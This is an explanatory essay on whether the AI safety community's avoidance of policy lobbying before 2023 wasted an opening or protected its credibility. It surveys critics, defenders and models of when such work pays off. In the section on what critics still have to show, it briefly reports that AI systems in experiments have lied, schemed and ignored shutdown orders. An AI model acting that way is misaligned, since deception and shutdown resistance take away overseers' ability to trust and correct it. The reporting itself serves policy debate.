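# The debate over what early restraint in AI policy advocacy cost or saved

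## What the restraint was and when it ended

For about twenty years before 2023, most people who thought that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe stayed out of politics. They did research, talked to other researchers and, in the later years, briefed officials or took jobs in government. Very few lobbied for a law or tried to win over the public. That changed quickly after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, people from the same circles had signed open letters, written for mass-market magazines and taken seats at an international summit on the risks of AI. They have argued ever since about whether their earlier restraint was a mistake.

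In this debate, advocacy means trying to get a government to adopt a stated policy by lobbying officials or persuading the public. Restraint is the community's habit, until about 2023, of avoiding lobbying, public campaigns and specific legislative demands.

### A small community

The AI safety community is a loose set of researchers, funders and organisations who work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Many have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, or to the "rationalist" internet forums, of which LessWrong is the best known. In these years they worried mainly about systems that did not yet exist, namely artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed humans.

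Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces AI safety back to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. In a 2003 paper, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the thought experiment of a machine that makes paperclips at everyone's expense, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley. Most academics paid little attention. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they wrote the field off as "very fringe", and Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Transformer itself has ties to the field, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds much of the community's work.

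Head counts of the AI safety field are rough, especially for earlier years. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 400 people worked in the field full-time in 2022, with 300 in technical research and 100 in everything else, from policy research to campaigning. By 2025 the total had reached about 1,100, and the non-technical part had grown fivefold to 500. McAleese checked team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. His curve for earlier years assumes that every organisation always had its present staff, which inflates the early figures. When a reader who had been around in 2015 guessed that at most 30 people did AI safety research then, McAleese agreed that his own figure of about 50 was too high. Another reader noticed that he had revised all his figures for past years upwards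 since the 2022 edition, and suspected that he was still missing people. Even doubling his 2022 figure would put only about 200 people worldwide in non-technical work.

Few of those people can have been advocates. McAleese's table classes nine organisations as advocacy bodies. Two of them, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, date from 2014. The Center for AI Safety dates from 2022, and the other six are dated 2023 or later. The labels are one person's judgement, and the table might omit groups that opened and folded before 2025. It also includes bodies such as the AI Now Institute, which belongs with the AI ethics advocates, the researchers and campaigners who focus on present harms such as bias and surveillance. Without them, the group that worried about catastrophe and had any policy staff was even smaller.

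### What the community did

Technical research came first, while Bostrom, Russell and a few others tried to interest other researchers in the problem. Funding came slowly. The charity evaluator GiveWell, from which Open Philanthropy later split off, published *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) after several years of informal discussions. Open Philanthropy began making grants for AI governance at about the same time, and for years its staff struggled to find enough projects they thought worth funding.

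Government drew attention well before 2022, though mostly as a place to work. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, argued in its *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* that policy mattered as much as technical research and had become relatively more neglected. Niel Bowerman (2019) wrote in *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* that the US government would probably be a key actor in how AI developed, and could either encourage or prevent a race in which developers cut corners on safety. He thought good outcomes were more likely if more thoughtful people with AI expertise worked in government, so he advised readers to acquire that expertise and take jobs there.

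The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which opened at Georgetown University in 2019, also relied on quiet expert advice, which meant briefing officials, writing research and placing trained people in government without a public campaign. Its purpose was to help policymakers prepare for the ways machine learning might alter international security. Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, discussed those changes on the 80,000 Hours podcast, where the hosts compared machine learning's possible reach to that of electricity on the battlefield, which let commanders talk to distant units at once. Expert advice of this kind can shape policy a good deal, but it doesn't give voters anything to support or legislators a bill to vote on.

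### The exceptions

Some people did speak publicly about AI during the period of restraint. In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial, and that July it published another calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Robert Miles started a YouTube channel about AI safety in 2017, and the journalist Kelsey Piper began covering the subject for Vox in 2018. Yudkowsky had also written a very long work of Harry Potter fan fiction. According to Transformer, many of today's prominent researchers say it helped bring them into the field.

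Academics also argued the case in the press. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review, Dafoe and Russell (2016) argued that deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who had specified its goals was dangerous because the results could be unpredictable and irreversible. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni published a reply, so the debate was fairly open. But Dafoe and Russell asked readers only to support the efforts already under way to solve the problem, and did not call for a law.

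Some people entered government. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, co-chaired the task force behind a US strategic plan for AI research, one of several official reports of 2016. He later founded CSET with Toner and others. His career is probably the best example of an expert advising quietly at a high level. Of all these exceptions, the weapons letter comes closest to full advocacy because it was public and contained a specific demand to governments, though it concerned weapons rather than superintelligence.

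### The reasons people gave

One reason for the restraint was that advocates had not agreed on a policy ask, meaning a specific measure they wanted a government to adopt. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, wrote in 2021 that it was "difficult to know" which policy goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Another reason was lock-in, the worry that a flawed early rule or framing would be hard to change later, since a group that has just lobbied for a law can hardly come back to ask for its opposite. Some feared that the issue would become partisan once politicians took it up, and that less would then get done. Many doubted that governments could handle AI competently. Jonah Sinick took up this question in MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) by looking at how policymakers had dealt with roughly similar events. Some also feared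 that loud claims about the power of AI might start a race between states that nobody would know how to stop.

Katja Grace, a critic of the restraint, compiled the fullest contemporary list of arguments for it in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), drawing on many months of conversation. Some people told her that a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, so that reckless developers would get there first. Others said that regulators were ignorant about advanced AI, partly because it did not exist yet and nobody understood it. Staff at the AI companies were also friends of the safety community, and campaigning against their work looked like a betrayal. The community feared it would lose the goodwill it thought it needed to get the companies to take safety seriously. Grace suspected that people had other motives they were less ready to defend.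 Obstructing somebody else's project is uncomfortable, and the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism, when it could have meant lobbying companies to agree on when to hold back a model. She agreed with another writer that the topic had been under a "quasi-taboo".

Grace was arguing against these views, and she admitted that she had only one person's view of a large community and that things might be different in Washington. She was also writing only about slowing AI down, and a person could have lobbied for other policies, such as mandatory reporting of serious accidents, without wanting that. Her essay therefore explains rather well why almost nobody demanded a slowdown, but less well why there were so few demands of any kind.

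Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* is better evidence of whether the uncertainty was sincere. In October and November 2022, the researchers wrote to 229 people they had reason to think knowledgeable about the field, and 107 replied. They asked for each person's overall plan for getting through the arrival of very powerful AI, and how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. The stated purpose was to address "limited strategic clarity", which the researchers considered a bottleneck. Specialists do not usually go to this trouble over a question they have settled, so the uncertainty seems sincere, whether or not it was right to wait for it to clear.

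### Twelve months of change

OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month in which that survey closed. The main events of the following year were these:

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
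- 29 March 2023: TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called the letter's demand too weak and argued for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.
- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.
- 1–2 November 2023: the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a joint declaration.

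The change of mind had started a little earlier than this list suggests. Grace's essay came out three weeks after ChatGPT, but she had been having the argument for months, and she wrote that other people had lately come to agree with her. Public demands followed in 2023, along with organisations that existed to make them, such as PauseAI and ControlAI. MIRI also moved its priorities from research towards policy and communications. In *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, Muehlhauser looked back on his remark of about two years before and wrote that "much has changed". He listed a dozen goals that he now thought would help, though he still called them tentative and began by saying that he thought the United States generally over-regulates.

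On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement, critics replied on the website fast.ai with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They agreed that extreme future risks belonged in the conversation but said these should not dominate it. They also asked why anyone should trust a society to manage the risks of future AI if it would not do the hard work of addressing the risks it already faced.

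Restraint as a general practice therefore ended in the spring of 2023. Experts continued to give quiet advice alongside the campaigns, and many people in the community still prefer that approach.

### Salience, windows and the problem of timing

Both critics and defenders of restraint use a few ideas from the study of politics and technology. Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue compared with others. If voters agree that AI is dangerous but rank it far below prices or health care, a politician gains little by acting on it. The Overton window is the range of views that people can voice in public without seeming extreme. The two can change separately, so a view may become respectable while hardly anybody cares about the issue.

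A policy window is a limited period in which change is possible. The political scientist John Kingdon described it as the meeting of three streams that mostly develop independently: people come to see some condition as a problem, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours action. A shock or an election can bring the streams together, but attention soon moves on, so those who already have a proposal when the window opens have a large advantage over those who start drafting then. The model can support either side of the debate about the years before 2023. If people did not yet see a problem and the political mood did not favour action, lobbying would have achieved little. But proposals take years to prepare, and a community that waits for the window to open before drafting them may miss it.

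The Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge, is that a government can easily change a technology's course early on, but knows too little about its effects then to regulate well. By the time the effects are plain, companies, jobs and habits depend on the technology and change is difficult. Fear of lock-in reflects the early problem, and regret over lost time reflects the later one. No date for acting avoids both problems, so anyone defending the wait has to show that the community learned more in the meantime than it lost in influence.

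### Where the positions part

Critics of restraint argue that the community wasted a period when few opponents had organised and a modest effort could have shaped the first rules. Its defenders argue that early lobbying would have damaged the community's credibility by making demands that were premature or wrong, and that waiting gave it time to learn. Others argue that early publicity itself did the harm, because talk of enormously powerful machines drew money and talent into building them.

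Each of these claims is about what would have happened had the community acted differently, which no one can observe directly. The facts around it are easier to check. If journalists and officials took warnings seriously before 2022, the opening for early advocacy was probably real. If they dismissed the warnings, ChatGPT may have drawn attention that no campaign could have. An opening would also have been of little use if no one had a policy worth asking for before 2023. AI ethics advocates and campaigners against autonomous weapons did press governments early, and their results give some idea of what early pressure could achieve. If the 2023 campaigns provoked opponents to organise with money and lobbyists of their own, earlier campaigns might have provoked them sooner, or might have won something before the opposition formed. The argument that publicity did harm depends on whether the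 warnings changed what founders and investors did.

How harshly to judge the people who waited depends on what they could have known. Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a known outcome was, makes the public response to ChatGPT look easier to foresee than it may have been in 2019.

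## The case that restraint wasted an opening

Several critics argue that the AI safety community threw away good years, though none of them sets out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their essays, it runs as follows:

1. Officials and voters need to hear an unfamiliar warning many times, over years, before they act on it.
2. Before 2023, no industry lobby had organised against rules on advanced AI.
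3. A few people could therefore have laid the groundwork cheaply, by explaining the danger to legislators, civil servants and journalists and going back to them regularly.
4. Hardly anyone did so.
5. AI companies used the time to build up money, products and political contacts, and anyone who now wants to restrain them starts far behind.

Few people on either side would dispute that the groundwork was missing. It is much less clear that laying it would have taken few resources or achieved anything, and the critics disagree about how hard people are to persuade.

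### Ambition in research, caution in politics

Grace made the earliest version of the complaint in December 2022, mainly objecting to inconsistency. In a mock conversation she wrote, people who fear that AI might kill everyone propose to prevent this by designing a godlike AI of perfect goodness. They admit that the plan is ambitious, but they say that it is important and that they are very clever. They give up after a decade and a half. When somebody then suggests trying to stop the dangerous machine from being built, they dismiss the idea as delusional because it would mean coordinating a lot of people.

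Grace accepted that slowing AI down would be hard. She objected that people responded to huge obstacles in technical alignment (the attempt to make an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) by working harder, but responded to them in politics by dropping the subject. She called the political response a "can't do attitude" and thought that if Yudkowsky had brought it to technical safety in 2005, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

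She also tried to show that slowing a technology is fairly ordinary. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone in the world pursues human cloning, even though countries never explicitly agreed to avoid it. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference. These cases show that societies do hold back valuable technologies out of caution. They are weaker evidence that a small group of outsiders can make this happen, since the people who called for restraint at Asilomar were the scientists doing the research.

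Part of the essay answers the fear that if careful developers slow down, reckless ones will win. Grace imagined two players who each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If that were all, both would build. But suppose that any building at all carries a 50 per cent chance of destroying everything, which costs each player ten units. The average payoff to a player is then:

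| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each player now does best by copying the other. If each expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to build. Much therefore depends on what they believe about the danger and about each other, and advocates can try to change those beliefs.

However, the result depends on the odds of disaster. With the same payoffs, a player gains by building, whatever the other player does, as long as the chance of disaster is below 45 per cent. Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent. She says that she made up the numbers in her example, and that human extinction is more than ten times as bad as the cost of building an AI. A larger loss would lower the threshold. Her example shows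 that a race was not inevitable, but not that people were unreasonable to fear one.

Grace had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research. Her first guess was "probably", and she mostly wanted people to think about it before saying no. She had been making the argument for months before ChatGPT came out, so it wasn't hindsight. But her argument was that people had failed to consider options, which doesn't show that a campaign in, say, 2017 would have worked.

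### Ten years too late

By 2026 the criticism had become much harsher. Gabriel Alfour, who devised the campaign group ControlAI's lobbying strategy, wrote that February that the community was "10 years too late" in telling the public and political elites about the risk of extinction. In the meantime, he said, the AI companies had gained their head start, and people were now hearing about the danger when no one had laid the groundwork.

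Alfour says that an advocate who wants a politician to act has to get the politician's attention, inform them, persuade them and then give them something to do. He thinks most AI policy organisations wrongly behave as if persuasion were the hard part, which is why they worry so much about looking respectable and staying inside the Overton window. In his experience it is the easiest part, because people care about staying alive once somebody tells them about the risk. Most of the politicians he dealt with had never heard of superintelligence. He cites as evidence the 112 British lawmakers who backed ControlAI's campaign in little more than a year.

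Alfour blames the delay on a habit he calls "the Spectre". In his account, whenever somebody starts to worry about extinction, the community offers a more comfortable option. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team, and a policy specialist can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction to policymakers. Each choice is easy to defend, but as a result almost nobody tells the public plainly what they fear. Alfour attributes the habit to anxiety, a taste for overly clever plans, and the many personal and financial ties between the community and the companies. The last of these causes has some independent support, since Grace had also found that friendship with AI researchers discouraged people from opposing their work. As a general theory, though, the Spectre is difficult to test because Alfour counts nearly every alternative to his own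 approach as a symptom of it.

A commenter who worked at OpenAI made a milder version of the criticism in a 2023 LessWrong discussion, writing that "doomers", people who consider an AI catastrophe very likely, had been "far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT". The commenter claimed to have predicted this in earlier arguments with Yudkowsky and others. If so, that would be a good answer to the charge of hindsight, but the commenter did not quote or date the predictions. The commenter also wanted the pessimists to draw the wider lesson that they trusted their own models of the world too much.

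One of the pessimists accepted part of this in a reply. From about 2018 to 2021 they had expected little from government, mainly because no policy on offer seemed likely to help. Colleagues were seeking positions of influence without any clear idea of what to do with them. But the pessimist also thought it was too early to say how much pessimism had been warranted, because governments might still do something actively harmful. *How much to update on recent AI governance moves?*, a conversation between two people who had both expected the worst, also ended in disagreement. One had become noticeably more hopeful and thought the new attention from governments might change how the world dealt with AGI. The other doubted that a shake-up could fix something so far from working.

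### Repetition and self-censorship

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, emphasised above all that persuasion takes time. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), he argued that officials need to hear the same message repeatedly, from several people who do not appear to be working together. He thinks researchers' preference for new ideas misleads them in politics, where ten groups do better by repeating one message than by each offering a different one. Funders make this worse by treating a second organisation with the same message as redundant. Senior people often told him that an institution was "already covered", and he would then find that somebody had given one talk there in 2023.

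To show how slowly opinions change, Segerie cites research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla on deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold personal conversations with voters on their doorsteps. Ten minutes of conversation shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly the distance from "somewhat opposed" to "slightly less opposed". He concludes that half an hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, will change almost nothing. The comparison is loose because voters often have settled opinions on the questions canvassers raise, whereas an official who has never heard of AGI has no opinion to defend. Such an official might be easier to convince but might also soon forget the meeting.

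Segerie's other complaint is self-censorship. He describes how about ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for "red lines" on AI, drafted a joint submission to an international consultation. The final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because the drafters feared that officials would stop reading. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks and then declined to sign. He admits that CeSIA had done much the same when it took the page about risks off its website to look more institutional.

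Segerie also searched the 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and found that fewer than 1 per cent explicitly mentioned existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Only one contained the word "takeover". A reader pointed out that around 7 per cent raised some worry about losing control of AI systems. Segerie accepted the figure but replied that only about ten submissions expressed that worry in terms of extinction or the loss of human power. He searched for exact phrases, so his results show how rarely the submissions used the community's vocabulary and probably understate how many shared some of its concerns.

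Segerie's examples from AI policy all date from 2023 or later. He is more forgiving than Alfour about the earlier period. He recalls that in 2022 some people proposed moving effort from technical research to buying time, and others answered that outreach would be done poorly and would therefore backfire. Segerie calls this "probably reasonable on the evidence of the time". His account therefore supports the claim that the community neglects advocacy now better than it supports the claim that holding back before ChatGPT was wrong.

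Segerie also disagrees with the other critics about how easy people are to convince, which matters to the argument. Grace, like Alfour, thought it was easy. She had never had trouble discussing AI risk with strangers, including many Uber drivers before the pandemic, and her weak guess was that the immovable sceptics were mostly intellectuals who moved in nearby circles. If she and Alfour are right, a community that starts late can catch up quickly, and the harm from waiting is limited to whatever the companies did in the meantime. If Segerie is right, the lost years were worth a lot, but using them well would have required the same people to visit the same offices year after year. Alfour's ten years point to a start in about 2016, when the whole field had perhaps a few dozen researchers, and even a modest campaign would have taken a large share of them.

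The two views are partly compatible. A legislator may agree within one meeting that superintelligence sounds dangerous and still do nothing about it for years. Alfour himself says that finding something useful for each politician to do takes a lot of work. Early conversations might have won sympathy with fairly little effort, while turning that sympathy into law would have taken much longer.

### Three researchers for every advocate

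Other critics say the habit continued after the period of restraint ended. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington group that lobbied Congress for binding safety rules. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of posts he wrote partly to raise money for CAIP, he estimated that the United States had about three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He thought the ratio should be reversed. He argued that research only helps if someone uses it to change a decision, just as a surveyor is far more useful to a thousand builders than to one.

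Green-Lowe counted researchers and advocates using the websites of organisations he knew, with some help from LinkedIn. He sorted people by job title, treating a "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate, and divided managers and support staff in proportion to what their organisations did. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 to one. He left out technical researchers, civil servants and most professors. He also left out British institutes whose work might well apply to the United States, which lowers the ratio, and his own ten staff, which raises it. Counting all ten as advocates would reduce the ratio to about 3.1. To allow for researchers who sometimes talk to officials, he assumed that they spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and were half as effective as professional advocates, and still got almost three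 to one.

Segerie's figure of 3.6, given a year later, is the same count without the rounding, so it is not independent confirmation. Green-Lowe did not publish his list of names because some of the organisations prefer to keep a low profile, but he offered to show it to people with good reason to ask. The estimate is probably good enough to show that researchers outnumbered advocates by a wide margin in 2025, though it does not establish what the right balance is. The ratio may have been even more lopsided before 2023, when few advocacy groups existed, but nobody seems to have counted. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* (2025) made a similar complaint about LessWrong, where governance and outreach still got little discussion even after MIRI had turned towards them.

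The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) closed in 2025 for lack of money. In two years its staff had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff and drafted a bill that would have required licences for the most advanced AI systems. Congressional offices accepted its edits to their draft bills in three cases. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker close to the rationalist community, had supported CAIP, but most large AI safety funders had turned it down. Critics of the community see the closure as proof that funders still avoid plain-spoken advocacy.

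A former employee who wrote about the closure gave a more mixed account. CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lost two founding team members after disagreements about strategy. Several people familiar with the funders said these problems mattered more than any dislike of advocacy. The employee still thought funders set the bar too high, and guessed that about 2.5 per cent of AI safety money went to direct lobbying, with a range of 1 to 15 per cent. The employee also said nobody really knew whether CAIP had achieved much. The failure of one organisation with real management problems is weak evidence that funders are generally averse to advocacy. The low share of money going to lobbying would be stronger evidence if someone could establish the figure more precisely.

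Alfour, Segerie and Green-Lowe all run or ran groups that would benefit if funders agreed with them. Segerie tells his readers to discount his views for this reason. All three have also spent more time in meetings with politicians than most of the people they criticise, so their accounts of those meetings deserve some weight even where their conclusions about funding are predictable.

### Whether a quiet issue helps a small group

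There is a good case that a small group does worse when few people are paying attention, though the idea of a wasted opening assumes it does better. On a quiet issue, legislators gain nothing with voters by defying an industry, and officials depend on whoever has the expertise and time to help them, which is usually business. A small group without money often needs public attention because it has no other way to make ignoring it risky for a politician.

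The critics can answer that business had no organised position on advanced AI before 2023. Companies that have not noticed an issue cannot use their advantages, and for a while the best-informed person in a policy discussion might have been someone from the AI safety community. This is plausible for briefings and background papers, but harder to believe for a law that would have cost large companies money.

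Green-Lowe argued against delaying lobbying for fear of provoking opponents, because any serious bill will meet opposition whenever it is introduced. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, many of them for battles over copyright, electricity and privacy, and at least one would notice a bill on AI safety. Opponents would then have time to respond, since a bill takes months to pass and a public relations firm can prepare a campaign against it in a couple of weeks.

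The argument that a bill creates its own opposition is a good one against waiting in 2025, but it weakens the claim that the earlier years were special. The big technology companies already had lobbyists in 2018, and they may not have lobbied against AI safety rules that year only because nobody had proposed any. That leaves the narrower claim that companies might have fought a modest requirement less hard before ChatGPT, or accepted it for the sake of good relations, because much less of their revenue depended on general-purpose chatbots.

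Segerie reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI with senior European Commission officials in 2023. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Public attention did not give campaigners equal access that year. This is limited evidence, though, because the figures cover only meetings, and ministers who fear bad headlines may act against the people they meet most often.

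A quiet period therefore probably suited preparation better than legislation. Green-Lowe argues that advocates learn politics only by practising it, and that the computer scientists and philosophers who made up much of the community had very little practice. They could have made their first mistakes before large sums depended on the outcome. They could also have got to know the staff of the relevant committees, which takes years and does not alarm lobbyists.

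### What the critics still have to show

An opening existed before ChatGPT only if somebody in power was willing to listen. The critics' best evidence of such willingness is CAIP's meetings in Congress and ControlAI's in Westminster, which all took place after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Grace's conversations with drivers go back further, and a few strangers were already worried. But a driver can agree that superintelligent robots sound bad without spending political capital, and Grace noted that people who saw a problem did not seem to rank it first. Green-Lowe estimated that even in the mid-2020s the average congressional staffer had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, and the figure can hardly have been higher before ChatGPT.

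Advocates would also have needed a policy worth asking for. Grace thought finding one was easier than people assumed, at least for anyone who simply wanted AI to go slower. Regulators often delay technologies they don't understand, usually without meaning to, because obstructing a technology takes less knowledge than making it work well. That is a fair point, but it doesn't help people who wanted rules for the most dangerous systems and freedom for the rest, and clumsy rules might have obstructed safety research too.

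Green-Lowe wants the developer of any billion-dollar model to have to consult someone else, such as an auditor, an insurer or a regulator, before releasing it. He is confident in this because AI systems have lied, schemed and ignored orders to shut down in experiments. His case for acting in 2025 does not automatically apply to 2017, because those results mostly date from after 2022 and he also says that deep uncertainty is appropriate at the very beginning of a field. Defenders of restraint say much the same about the years before ChatGPT.

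Finally, early gains had to last long enough to affect what the companies did. A federal law probably would have lasted, since Congress fully repeals fewer than one law per two-year term on average, but a bad law would have been just as hard to remove. In 2017 the most celebrated AI systems played board games, and a bill written with them in mind might have missed chatbots. CAIP tried to address this problem in its own draft by creating an office to update the technical thresholds. Gains short of a law are easier to win but also easier to lose. President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025. An official who understood the danger in 2017 might have changed jobs well before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

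## The case that restraint protected credibility and bought time to learn

Defenders of restraint think the AI safety community used the years before ChatGPT fairly well. They argue that a new field gets few chances to make a first impression on officials, journalists and other scientists, and that the evidence for catastrophic risk was then mostly theoretical. Campaigners who relied on it might have looked like cranks for years. By holding back, the community gained time to train experts, win some standing in universities and stay on good terms with AI researchers. When politicians suddenly wanted advice in 2023, they turned to these people, who had not yet backed a bad bill or made a failed prediction.

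Advocates of restraint were making some of these arguments well before ChatGPT, so they did not invent them later to excuse themselves. The claim that waiting had helped came later, mostly from people who had waited.

### "I reject the premise"

In the summer of 2023, a LessWrong reader asked, in a post titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, why nobody had spent the previous ten or twenty years writing accessible material, training people to face the media and cultivating politicians. One commenter answered "I reject the premise" and said that public communication had gone well since ChatGPT. According to the commenter, top researchers and companies now treated extinction from AI as a semi-respectable worry, newspapers had been sympathetic, the Center for AI Safety had found credible mainstream signatories, and the British government was putting millions into safety work.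 The commenter thought this was "obviously" the result of twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists, and that only people who thought strict international treaties were the minimum needed could call it an utter failure.

"Obviously" is too strong, because ChatGPT had been public for about seven months and could explain much of the newspapers' interest even without any groundwork. The signatures are better evidence that the groundwork helped. Somebody had to know whom to ask, and years of contact between the community and the AI companies probably made it easier to get three competing chief executives to sign the same sentence.

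A former staff member of the Future of Humanity Institute gave a more modest defence, that there were too few people to do more. In about 2019, staff there discussed the growing hostility between AI safety researchers and AI ethics advocates, and one of them guessed that it might explode once AI worries became mainstream. They had ideas for reducing it, such as helping each side attend the other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. A project to test ways of talking to the public about extreme risks failed for the same reason. The institute had dozens of topics that each deserved a whole organisation but got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's time. Even with hindsight, the former staff member thought the senior staff had chosen their work well. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival that people at the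 United Nations later read.

The account is believable because it admits what the institute missed. But a staff shortage explains the silence without making it a good strategy. The shortage is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the quiet years were used to build capacity, since a leading institute still had nobody to spare in 2019.

Another commenter asked critics to name anything that particular people, such as Miles, Piper and Matheny, could have done better. Miles and Piper had spent those years explaining AI risk to the public, so their success is an argument for doing more of that.

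Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who joined DeepMind in 2020, described a more deliberate choice. For at least a couple of years he had expected the subject to go mainstream and the quality of discussion to fall when it did. He did not think he could write persuasively enough to prevent that, so he decided to have detailed conversations with individuals and small groups instead, especially people who make important decisions. This was a major reason he went to work for a company. He thought the plan had "fared pretty well", but warned that outsiders would not see much evidence of it.

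The speed of the change did surprise Shah. He had assumed that the community's demands would grow gradually as it convinced more people, and if he had foreseen the jump, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready. The community could have drafted such demands in private without losing credibility, so restraint did not require this failure to prepare.

A commenter who had worked in Washington for about a year and a half described a similar group of quiet advisers there. The commenter knew ten to twenty of them well and had met perhaps a hundred, most of whom had started before 2022 and held ordinary jobs in government or think tanks. They tended to put the chance of extinction at 0.5 to 10 per cent, lower than the estimates of 30 per cent or more that are common on LessWrong, and so cared more about policies that would also help if there was no catastrophe. The commenter credited the group's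 field with "direct policy successes" in limiting China's supply of AI chips. American officials also had their own strategic reasons for the limits, and nobody has separated the advisers' influence from those reasons.

A commenter in the thread also offered a rather backhanded defence of restraint, arguing that the world was better off without much popular writing from LessWrong's contributors. Most people accept a simple argument that very capable AI could be dangerous, the commenter wrote, but these writers also love exotic theories about decision-making and consciousness, which are harder to defend.

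### When early work pays

Ord set out the theory behind the case for waiting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), written for the Global Priorities Project, a small research group in Oxford. He started from what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the less anyone can tell about its form or what would help. A person who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer might then learn that another risk was worse, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Other things being equal, an hour of work is therefore worth more the later it comes.

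Ord then gave several reasons why other things are not equal. It is easier to change direction before a large effort has gone into the wrong plan. People who gain skills or influence early can use them for longer. A movement that recruits early can grow, and he thought an hour of recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some tasks also have to be done in order, just as each storey of a skyscraper has to be built before the next. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have ten times as much.

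In politics, Ord's theory suggests training advisers early and drafting detailed laws late, which is roughly what the community did. But Ord counted "gaining political or other influence" among the lasting improvements to make early, and he listed advocates for the cause among the resources that remain useful whatever the problem turns out to be. Someone who got to know a committee's staff in 2016 could have drawn on that relationship to promote any law that later seemed necessary. The theory counts against demanding a specific law in 2016 but supports meeting legislators that year. Ord's main reservation was that a movement that grows too fast may lose its original values or collapse.

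His advice also assumed plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. The median among the leading researchers in the sample was 2050. He concluded that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. If less time remained, it would be easier to judge which specific work would be useful, and new recruits would have fewer years to recruit others.

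Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute worked on this problem a year later. As Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, pointed out, many people would have the chance to prepare for AI that arrived late, but only those already working could prepare for AI that arrived soon. He compared an extra unit of safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with a unit aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

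v(S) / v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of the extra work, p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant work done now would be, and r is the total work people will have done by the time they need an answer. Researchers at the institute supplied guesses for each ratio. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so preparing for early AI looked about three times as valuable even though early AI was much less likely. He also built a model in which early work attracts further work. It replaced the last two ratios with a comparison of how much work each problem had already received, for which the median guess was 3. The result was 0.66, which made preparing for late AI about 1.5 times as valuable as preparing for early AI.

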